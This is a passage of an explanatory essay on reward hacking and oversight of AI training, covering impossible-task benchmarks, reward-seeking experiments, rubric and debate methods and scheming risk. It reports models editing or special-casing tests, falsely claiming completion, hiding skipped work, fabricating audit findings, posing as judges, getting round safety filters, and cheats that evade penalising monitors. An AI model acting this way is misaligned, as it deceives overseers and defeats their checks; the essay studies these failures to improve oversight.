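Here Δθ is how much one batch of training adds to the model's tendency towards the behaviour, π is the share of attempts that show it, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. On the hard problem, special-casing starts with a gain of about 0.04κη per batch. By the time it makes up 20% of attempts, the gain is about 0.36κη, nine times as much. A cheat can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become dominant. A developer who reads 100 attempts while the cheating rate is 1% has a 37% chance of seeing no cheating.

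The report's developers used this idea to predict how a model's behaviour would change during reinforcement learning. Their predictions were better when they used both a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage than when they used the starting frequency alone.

Training can also spread habits that earn no reward themselves. Suppose half of all attempts end with a confident summary, and 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the rest. If the next round simply copied the passing attempts, 60% of them would have confident summaries, even though the checker never reads the summary. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation of this effect in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and an unrelated trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common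 when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no action showed it to begin with.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

An ordinary benchmark can't show how often a model cheats, because a successful cheat and an honest solution both count as passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that no honest solution can pass. The pass rate is then the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

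Each task had two versions. The "one-off" version changed the expected result of a single test. For a function that removes duplicates, the changed test might require 1, 1, 2 to become 1, 3. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added another that required a different result for the same input.

Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, wrote the altered tests. For the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real changes to Python projects, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human-written fix and on an empty change. Both should have failed. The researchers discarded any task where either passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

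The models could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if the tests were faulty. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short, self-contained programming problems.

The one-off figure may slightly exaggerate dishonesty. OpenAI's audits found that real test suites often require details that the task description leaves out, so a model might reasonably learn to trust the tests over the description. That explanation doesn't apply to the conflicting tasks, because no ordinary function can return two different outputs for the same input.

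The models cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, made every comparison come out as equal, or kept a record of earlier calls so that the same input could give different answers. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
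| --- | --- |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| Hidden tests | Almost no cheating, but models also did worse on the ordinary tasks |
| One submission instead of several | The average fell from 38% to 33%, and honest success on the ordinary tasks from 83% to 80% |
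| A way to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%; Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less |

The last row suggests that GPT-5 and o3 cheated largely because they had no other way to finish. Training could easily cause this if the checker gives zero both to failed attempts and to honest reports that the task is impossible, because then only cheating has a positive advantage. Developers who want models to learn to report impossible tasks honestly have to reward those reports.

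### Figures from 2026

Developers now run similar evaluations on their own models, and Bowkis and colleagues cite two of the results. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures don't show which model is more honest, because the first measures attempts to cheat and the second measures false claims, and a model can do either without the other.

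The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces Anthropic's cheating rates for five of its models, with and without an added instruction not to cheat:

| Model | Default | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

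Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which is what 40 attempts per model would produce. If that was the number, each default rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the differences in the first column mean very little. The drop from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is too large to be chance. Opus 4.7 seems to have become better at following an instruction not to cheat, but no less likely to cheat without one.

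An instruction meant to reduce cheating doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, includes impossible tasks in which a model operates a computer through its graphical interface. With the instruction, Mythos Preview's cheating rate on these tasks fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

The evidence on newer models comes from different measurements. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used trial submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

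When Anthropic monitored use of Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it found that fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs included attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. The model made these attempts to finish the user's task. This rate can't be compared with the 45%, because most everyday requests have an honest solution. It still matters for a widely used system, since 0.01% of a million outputs is 100.

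### From passing tests to pleasing the grader

A model that special-cases tests may have learned a few tricks that work, without learning anything about a grader. Or it may have learned to predict what the grader will reward and then do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second *reward-seeking* and define it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

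Reward-seeking is hard to detect. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and an honest model behave identically. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. Their method, in simplified form, takes four steps:

1. Choose a harmless matter of style, such as whether Python code uses single or double quotation marks.
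2. Generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. Train one copy of the model on them.
3. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use double quotation marks.

In symbols, the result is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

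where R is the share of programs with double quotation marks. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The documents need to set the two preferences against each other. If a model learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks, it might use them because it assumed that users liked them too.

To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

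The team then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed much less.

The most worrying result came from a task in which the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish its work. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

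| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at about the same 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't make it less honest. The other set made it keep its promise far more often. This is good news for cases where the grader rewards honesty, but it means the model's honesty depended heavily on its prediction of what would score well.

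The team also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so training in reward hacking seems to have made it more reward-seeking in general.

### How far the reward-seeking result extends

Training of this kind may not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. The effect didn't appear. This was a course project, but vigji published the code and data, so others can check it. The o3 results come from a single training run, and models released to the public also get safety training.

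Some evidence comes from other models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding from a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers weakened that model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training score fell.

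The variety of the training may be one reason the results differ. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if the training was varied enough.

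Suppose a training run has 100,000 groups of attempts, split roughly evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets practice in about 10,000 groups if there are 10 kinds of task, but in only about 100 if there are 1,000. The strategy "find out what the grader wants and do it" gets practice in all 100,000 groups either way.

But "do what the developers want" also works on every kind of task where the grader is right. Variety removes narrow tricks but favors neither honest work nor reward-seeking. Those two score differently only on tasks where the grader is wrong, and there the reward-seeker scores higher. Adding more kinds of checkable task will therefore help honesty only if the new checkers are good. Nobody has yet established whether variety explains the difference between o3 and Olmo 3.

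### Does the habit spread to other work?

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, training on open reward hacking made a model misbehave more on prompts unlike those it had trained on. The misbehaviour included attempts to sabotage safety research.

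A plausible explanation is that training rarely teaches one behaviour in isolation. A model is trained on a great deal of text about people who cheat, so when it is later rewarded for cheating, it may also take on other traits that the text associates with cheating.

If that is right, it should matter whether the cheating counts as wrong. The Anthropic team tested this by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learns to cheat, but its instructions now allow it, so training doesn't reward it for going against what developers asked. Developers leave the permission out after training. The method reduced the wider misconduct but didn't eliminate it, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which the model still picked up unwanted behaviour. It also doesn't fix the checker, which still accepts wrong work.

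In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes this problem in practice, drawing mainly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects with little human involvement. The models often stopped early, reported that they had finished, and listed everything they had done in a way that hid what they had skipped. They tended to skip the parts that were hardest to get right and hardest to check.

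When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published result, for example, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. If Greenblatt then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately answered no, so the information had been available to it.

Using a second AI system as a reviewer helped on simpler work. On harder projects, the reviewer sometimes accepted the work as sound because of the write-up, occasionally even when it had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Runs that involved cheating could also get better reviews than honest ones, because they looked more impressive despite achieving less. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing good work, especially where checking is hard.

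This is one person's account, and Greenblatt acknowledges that such demanding use leads to more misconduct than ordinary programming. Some of the failures may also come from a lack of ability, and Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, which could be a sensible precaution against losing its work. But the account fits Epoch AI's later experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeated trials out of its write-up.

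Greenblatt describes the pattern as "apparent-success-seeking", a collection of habits that make work look successful, and doesn't think the models have a hidden plan. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that this behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks like Greenblatt's own, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can help.

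### Cheating that starts on uncheckable work

The Anthropic experiment suggests that dishonesty can spread from checkable work to other work. Greenblatt instead puts most of the blame on training for hard-to-check tasks. If a grader rewards a research report for thoroughness but can't tell whether every step took place, a model can score well by skipping a difficult step and not mentioning it. If Greenblatt is right, fixing the programming tests would do little to reduce dishonesty in research reports.

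In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other AI models for hidden bad behaviour. One scoring method rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its findings were. The other gave a yes-or-no reward for investigations of models in which the researchers had planted a bad behaviour. The auditor learned to game both methods, by making up alarming findings or by describing conclusions it hadn't established.

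They got better results by having a judge model compare two investigations of the same target. They also gave the auditor models with nothing to find in half of the training cases, so that it couldn't do well by always raising an alarm. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and hardly ever raised false alarms.

Both explanations have some support, and they call for different remedies. If cheating spreads from programming tests, developers should fix those tests first, which is comparatively easy. If models learn to cheat directly from weak graders, developers need better graders for research and writing. Researchers could separate the two effects by training identical models with the same graders for open-ended work but different amounts of cheating on programming tests, then comparing how honestly the models report on the open-ended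 work.

### Checkers expose cheating and also teach it

Cheating is easiest to catch when a machine can check the work. If a model writes a program that only passes the tests it has seen, a developer can find out by running new ones, which isn't possible with a strategy memo. But automatic checkers are also much faster than human graders, so a model trained with them gets far more chances to stumble on a loophole and far more practice using it.

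Even on programming tasks, cheats get harder to spot as the work becomes more realistic. When Zhong and colleagues showed language models the records of successful cheats, the models caught 86–89% of those on short problems but only 42–65% of those on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks.

Penalising every cheat that a monitor catches can make a model's cheating harder to detect. Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times and the monitor catches 650. If training gives those 650 a score of zero and the other 350 full marks, the model learns to prefer the kinds of cheat that the monitor misses. The monitor's count could fall to zero while the cheating continued. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar when people judge AI research, because training for reviewers' approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

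A reward-seeking model makes this worse, because it may simply learn where the penalties apply. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that alignment training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders. In their own experiment, GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and then chose the option users would prefer.

Developers can partly protect themselves by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to measure, as they do with hidden tests.

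The checker still seems worth having for programming, since developers can fix a loophole in a test once they find it. The greater danger is that a model learns to exploit loopholes and keeps doing so in work where nobody can find them.

Impossible tasks can help there too, because nobody has to judge the quality of the work. A developer could ask an agent to summarise five interviews but supply only four. Anyone could see that a fifth summary was made up, even though most people would find it hard to say whether the other four were fair.

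## What can supervise work that no machine can check?

People can judge whether a few interview summaries are fair, but training needs thousands of judgements. Some work is also too long or too technical for people to judge well even once.

Researchers have four main substitutes for a checker. They can use an AI system to grade the work against a list of criteria, have two AI systems argue about it before a judge, give the checkable parts to a solver, or train a system on checkable tasks and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to other tasks. All four still need a judgement that no fixed rule can make, and they usually fail at that judgement.

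### Grading against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria with weights. For a question about a child's fever, it might give 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for explaining that the dose depends on weight and 2 for mentioning fluids. A language model reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the share of points earned:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

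Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. An answer that leaves out the dose scores 7/10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the special case with a single criterion that a program can check, such as "the tests pass".

Rubrics let developers train models on questions that have no single right answer, and they can also supplement automatic checking. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

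The grader can be wrong, though, and training exploits its mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just started to mark as met. A panel of three leading models, which played no part in the training, graded the same answers. These are the shares of new credits that all three rejected:

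| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising after the answers stopped improving. On a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several parts. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

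A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. When the panel used the rubric to compare medical answers from the strong-grader run with the original model's, it preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. Their evidence for this cause is a correlation, and the panel's overall preferences are still AI models' opinions. But the explanation is plausible, because adding relevant-looking text is the easiest way to earn points under such a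 rubric.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking then means that training increases the bias. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a second, stronger model grade the same answers every 20 steps. A grader that is always too generous by the same amount can't widen the gap between the two scores, so a growing gap is a warning sign.

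The same method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This reduces the reward the model can get from exploiting any one loophole, but it can't add criteria that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

### Debate

Whoever writes a rubric has to anticipate the faults an answer might have, whereas in a debate a second model looks for faults in the answer itself.

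*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training models through a zero-sum debate game. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576), but suppose one model gives the total as 82,026. It must then give a count for each half of the range. It might give 43,390 for the lower half, which is right, and 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. If the total is wrong, either at least one of the two counts is wrong or they don't add up to the total. An opposing model picks a half whose count is wrong, and the first model must then give counts for the two halves of that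 half. After 20 splits, only a single number is in dispute. The judge does 20 additions and tests whether that one number is prime, instead of testing about a million.

Irving and colleagues relate the length of a debate to the difficulty of the questions it can settle. Let H be the judge's procedure, which must run in polynomial time, and q the question. If one model supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle the problems in NP. If a second model can reply with an objection y, the first one wins when

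$$\exists x\; \forall y : H(q, x, y) = \text{accept}$$

In words, the first model has a statement that survives every possible objection. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

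*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. In its proof, one model writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a million logical operations, the judge reads about 23 bits.

### When nobody can find the flaw

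The PSPACE result assumes that both models have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the opponent has to identify which half is wrong, and a real model may not be able to.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call the resulting difficulty the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest model presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither model can tell which. The honest model may know that the conclusion is false, but it has to point to the wrong step. If it picks a step at random, 99% of the time the judge will see the objection fail and side with the dishonest model.

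In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which a model has to write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest model can then win without superhuman effort. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for even an AI system to produce.

A later protocol puts the burden of proof on the model making the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither model can find a flaw in the prover's argument, the prover can't show that any of the estimates is unreasonable,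 so it loses.

However, some correct arguments lose too. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 smaller claims to be true, and the estimator gives each of them 99%. If the claims are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true (0.99¹⁰⁰). The protocol therefore accepts only arguments that still hold when these probabilities change slightly. This requirement seems reasonable, since the proof that false claims lose on average doesn't depend on it. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's main theorem.

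All these protocols assume that at least one model argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption by relying on developers' ability to save and restore a model's state. They ask one question, reset the model, then ask another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first. In a test with an image classifier in place of a human judge, the method typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, even for a computation that would otherwise need 67 million consultations.

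The method works only if changing a small share of the individual judgements wouldn't change the final answer. It also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the developers don't reset.

### Does debate help real judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about a technical subject they knew little about, such as supersonic airliners. About half of them started with a false belief about the subject.

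People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Guessing would give 50%, so they went from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one of the statements. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

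*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The experiments used programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A critic's objections helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the objections instead of just summarising them. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test for both conditions before they rely on a critic.

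Critics can also help compare models. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) rank models on mathematics questions by having other models look for errors in their answers. People rule on specific objections that AI judges can't agree on. As with the bank's transfer-fee function, an answer may still be wrong even if no critic finds a fault.

### Training with a critic

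Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model. A weaker model judged its solutions to mathematics problems, either alone or after reading a critic's objections. The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of the training in both cases. A third run trained on the correct answers for comparison:

| Source of the training scores | Best accuracy on new problems |
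| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap, but its effect later in training matters more. With the judge alone, the model's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, the model didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy held up. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

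The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. With a limit it behaved better, but it still made up quotations against a deliberately weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally produce this kind of manipulation unless developers restrict the debaters. They also expect judges to struggle more with persuasive arguments on questions with no objective answer.

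*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the further problem that the choice and framing of statements in a debate can influence the judge's other beliefs, even when every statement is accurate and the verdict is right. This matters most for human judges, because they will remember the debate.

For now, debate is mostly a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

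### Handing the checkable parts to a solver

Good debates tend to end on a small point that someone can look up. People can sometimes find such points from the start and let a program combine them.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, built a system that does this for the actions of AI agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The system then judges the booking:

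1. A language model breaks the request into conditions and lists the facts needed to test them.
2. Ordinary code reads the facts that have a fixed format, such as prices and dates. The language model answers any remaining questions with yes or no.
3. The system writes the conditions in Dafny, a language for programs and their proofs, and an automatic solver called Z3 works out whether they all hold.

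The agent spent $450 on a flight and $300 on a hotel, which is within the budget. But the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel stay starts on 15 March, so the system rejects the booking. A language model that reads the whole record and gives an overall verdict can easily miss a one-day difference.

Zhou and colleagues' system was more accurate than a language model judging on its own, by 24–31 percentage points on tests of whether agents had faked their results and by 5–12 points on everyday tasks such as ordering food or booking travel. However, the "correct" verdicts came from a vote among three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which also served as the language model inside the system. A mistake shared by all three would count as the right answer.

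In the Paris example, the solver only has to confirm that 750 is at most 800 and compare two dates, which any program could do. The improvement probably comes less from the solver than from asking the language model narrow questions and not letting it do the logic.

The formula in the Paris example also doesn't quite match the request. The user wanted the hotel to start *on* the day of arrival, but the formula only requires it to start on or after that day. A booking from 20 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for four nights.

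Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the system's remaining errors come from translating the request or extracting the facts. Small error rates add up. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, all ten will be right only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

The user is the best person to check the translation, but few users can read Dafny. Users can instead answer questions about concrete cases, as the developers in the TiCoder study did. For example, two models could translate the request separately, and a solver could search for a booking that one version accepts and the other rejects. The user would then see a question such as "Is it all right if the hotel starts on 20 March?" This method would miss a mistake that both models make, but it would often catch a slip like the one in the Paris example.

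### Training where checking is possible

People could also train a model on work they can check and rely on it to do well on work they can't. Researchers have studied two versions of this. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, people train the model on easy problems with correct answers and test it on harder ones. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, including the wrong ones.

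Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the second version in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They found that the stronger model often did better than its teacher. Researchers measure the improvement as the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the stronger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

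Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a recent attempt to improve on this. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

The result is weaker evidence about uncheckable work. Both models in the test were small, and the agents could send each idea to a server that scored it, so they had a checker while looking for a method that didn't need one. Anthropic reports that the agents also gamed the scoring in ways it hadn't expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

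How well training carries over to new work depends heavily on how similar that work is to the training tasks. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy problems usually helped with harder ones of the same kind. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, training made almost no difference or hurt performance.

Real tasks also have complications that simplified experiments leave out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods on data with three of them: a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth, far more examples of one kind than another, and questions that can't be answered from the information given. The conspicuous feature misled every method, and the methods were often overconfident about questions of value. Without correct answers to compare against,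 such failures could go unnoticed, according to the paper.

Some things can't carry over because the model has no information about them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method in which a model generates its own labels, without human answers. In one test, an imagined user liked poems about the sun, but the prompt didn't mention this preference. When the model had to choose the better of two poems, the method did no better than guessing.

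### Deciding whether to delete a shared branch

Suppose Ana asks an agent to delete the shared branch `report` if nobody needs it any more, and Ben's commit E is still on it. All four methods can help with this request, but at different points.

Partial formalisation is a good place to start, because much of the question concerns facts that a program can look up. The team might adopt this rule:

$$\text{delete} \iff \text{no open request to merge it} \;\wedge\; (\text{all its commits are in the main version} \;\vee\; \text{every author agrees})$$

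Git and the hosting service can settle everything except whether the authors agree. Suppose there is no open request to merge the branch, but E isn't in the main version. The decision then depends on whether Ben agrees. A language model searches the team's messages and finds one in which Ben wrote, "Fine to drop it once I've saved my notes." A yes-or-no answer would omit his condition, so the model could easily record the wrong fact.

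The rule itself may also be wrong. It mentions only authors, but a tester who has never added a commit may have a nightly job that downloads `report`. In a debate, a critic could find and name the job, and the judge could confirm it by opening one file. The critic might also object that deleting the branch loses E, and the agent might reply that the main version has the same changes under another commit. The judge can check that reply by comparing the files.

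Debate can't establish whether Ben has saved his notes unless the models can see his computer. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about a coin toss, which two debaters can't usefully argue about if nobody ever reveals the coin. Rewinding the models wouldn't help either, because Guan and colleagues' method needs an answer that survives a few changed judgements, and a single "no" from Ben would reverse this one.

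Developers who want agents to handle such requests well can use a rubric in training. It might give 3 points for listing the commits that would be lost, 3 for looking for other uses of the branch, and 4 for asking the remaining authors and waiting for their replies. An agent that meets the first two criteria but deletes the branch a second after messaging Ben should get 6 points, because it didn't wait for his reply. A careless grader will give it 10. A program can check more reliably whether the agent waited by comparing the time of the deletion with the time of Ben's reply.

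To use transfer, developers could train a model on old repositories in which people deleted branches and sometimes had to restore them, since the outcomes are known. But if only one deletion in 200 was a mistake, a model that approves every deletion is right 99.5% of the time, so developers would have to give the rare mistakes extra weight. The model could then learn which signs usually mean that someone still needs a branch. An agent with 50 branches to tidy could use this to ask people about only the five doubtful ones.

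It still had no information about Ben's plans, just as the model in the poetry experiment had none about the sun. But the agent can now ask Ben a precise question, "Have you saved your notes from `report`?", which he can answer in a few seconds. A general question like "Does anyone need this branch?" might get no reply in a busy team chat. The agent should leave the branch alone until Ben answers.

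## Where does alignment effort matter most?

A company has nobody to ask whether its next AI model is safe to release, so its researchers have to work out an answer from indirect evidence. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has limited staff and money, and people disagree about where these would do the most good.

Bowkis and colleagues would concentrate alignment effort on research tasks that people judge badly. Joe Carlsmith would first automate the research that people can check, then use it to improve oversight of the rest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, think the main bottleneck is designing metrics for automated researchers to optimise, which is a reason to work on specifications and checkers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, worry more about a shortage of people who can check AI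 work and who pays when nobody checks it.

### The case for work that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches whether the next one is safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the new model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves, and argue that the estimate could still be disastrously wrong:

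1. Nobody can measure alignment directly, because researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They measure proxies, such as its answers to honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and then judge what these imply about its behaviour elsewhere.
2. People often make such judgements badly without noticing. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, despite the lack of evidence for it.
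3. Errors in AI research may be harder to catch than human ones. Training for reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, and agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
4. Results from similar agents tend to share errors, so a large pile of evidence may be much weaker than it looks.
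5. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. With a powerful AI system, the event that exposes the mistake may be its release, and nobody may be able to undo the harm.

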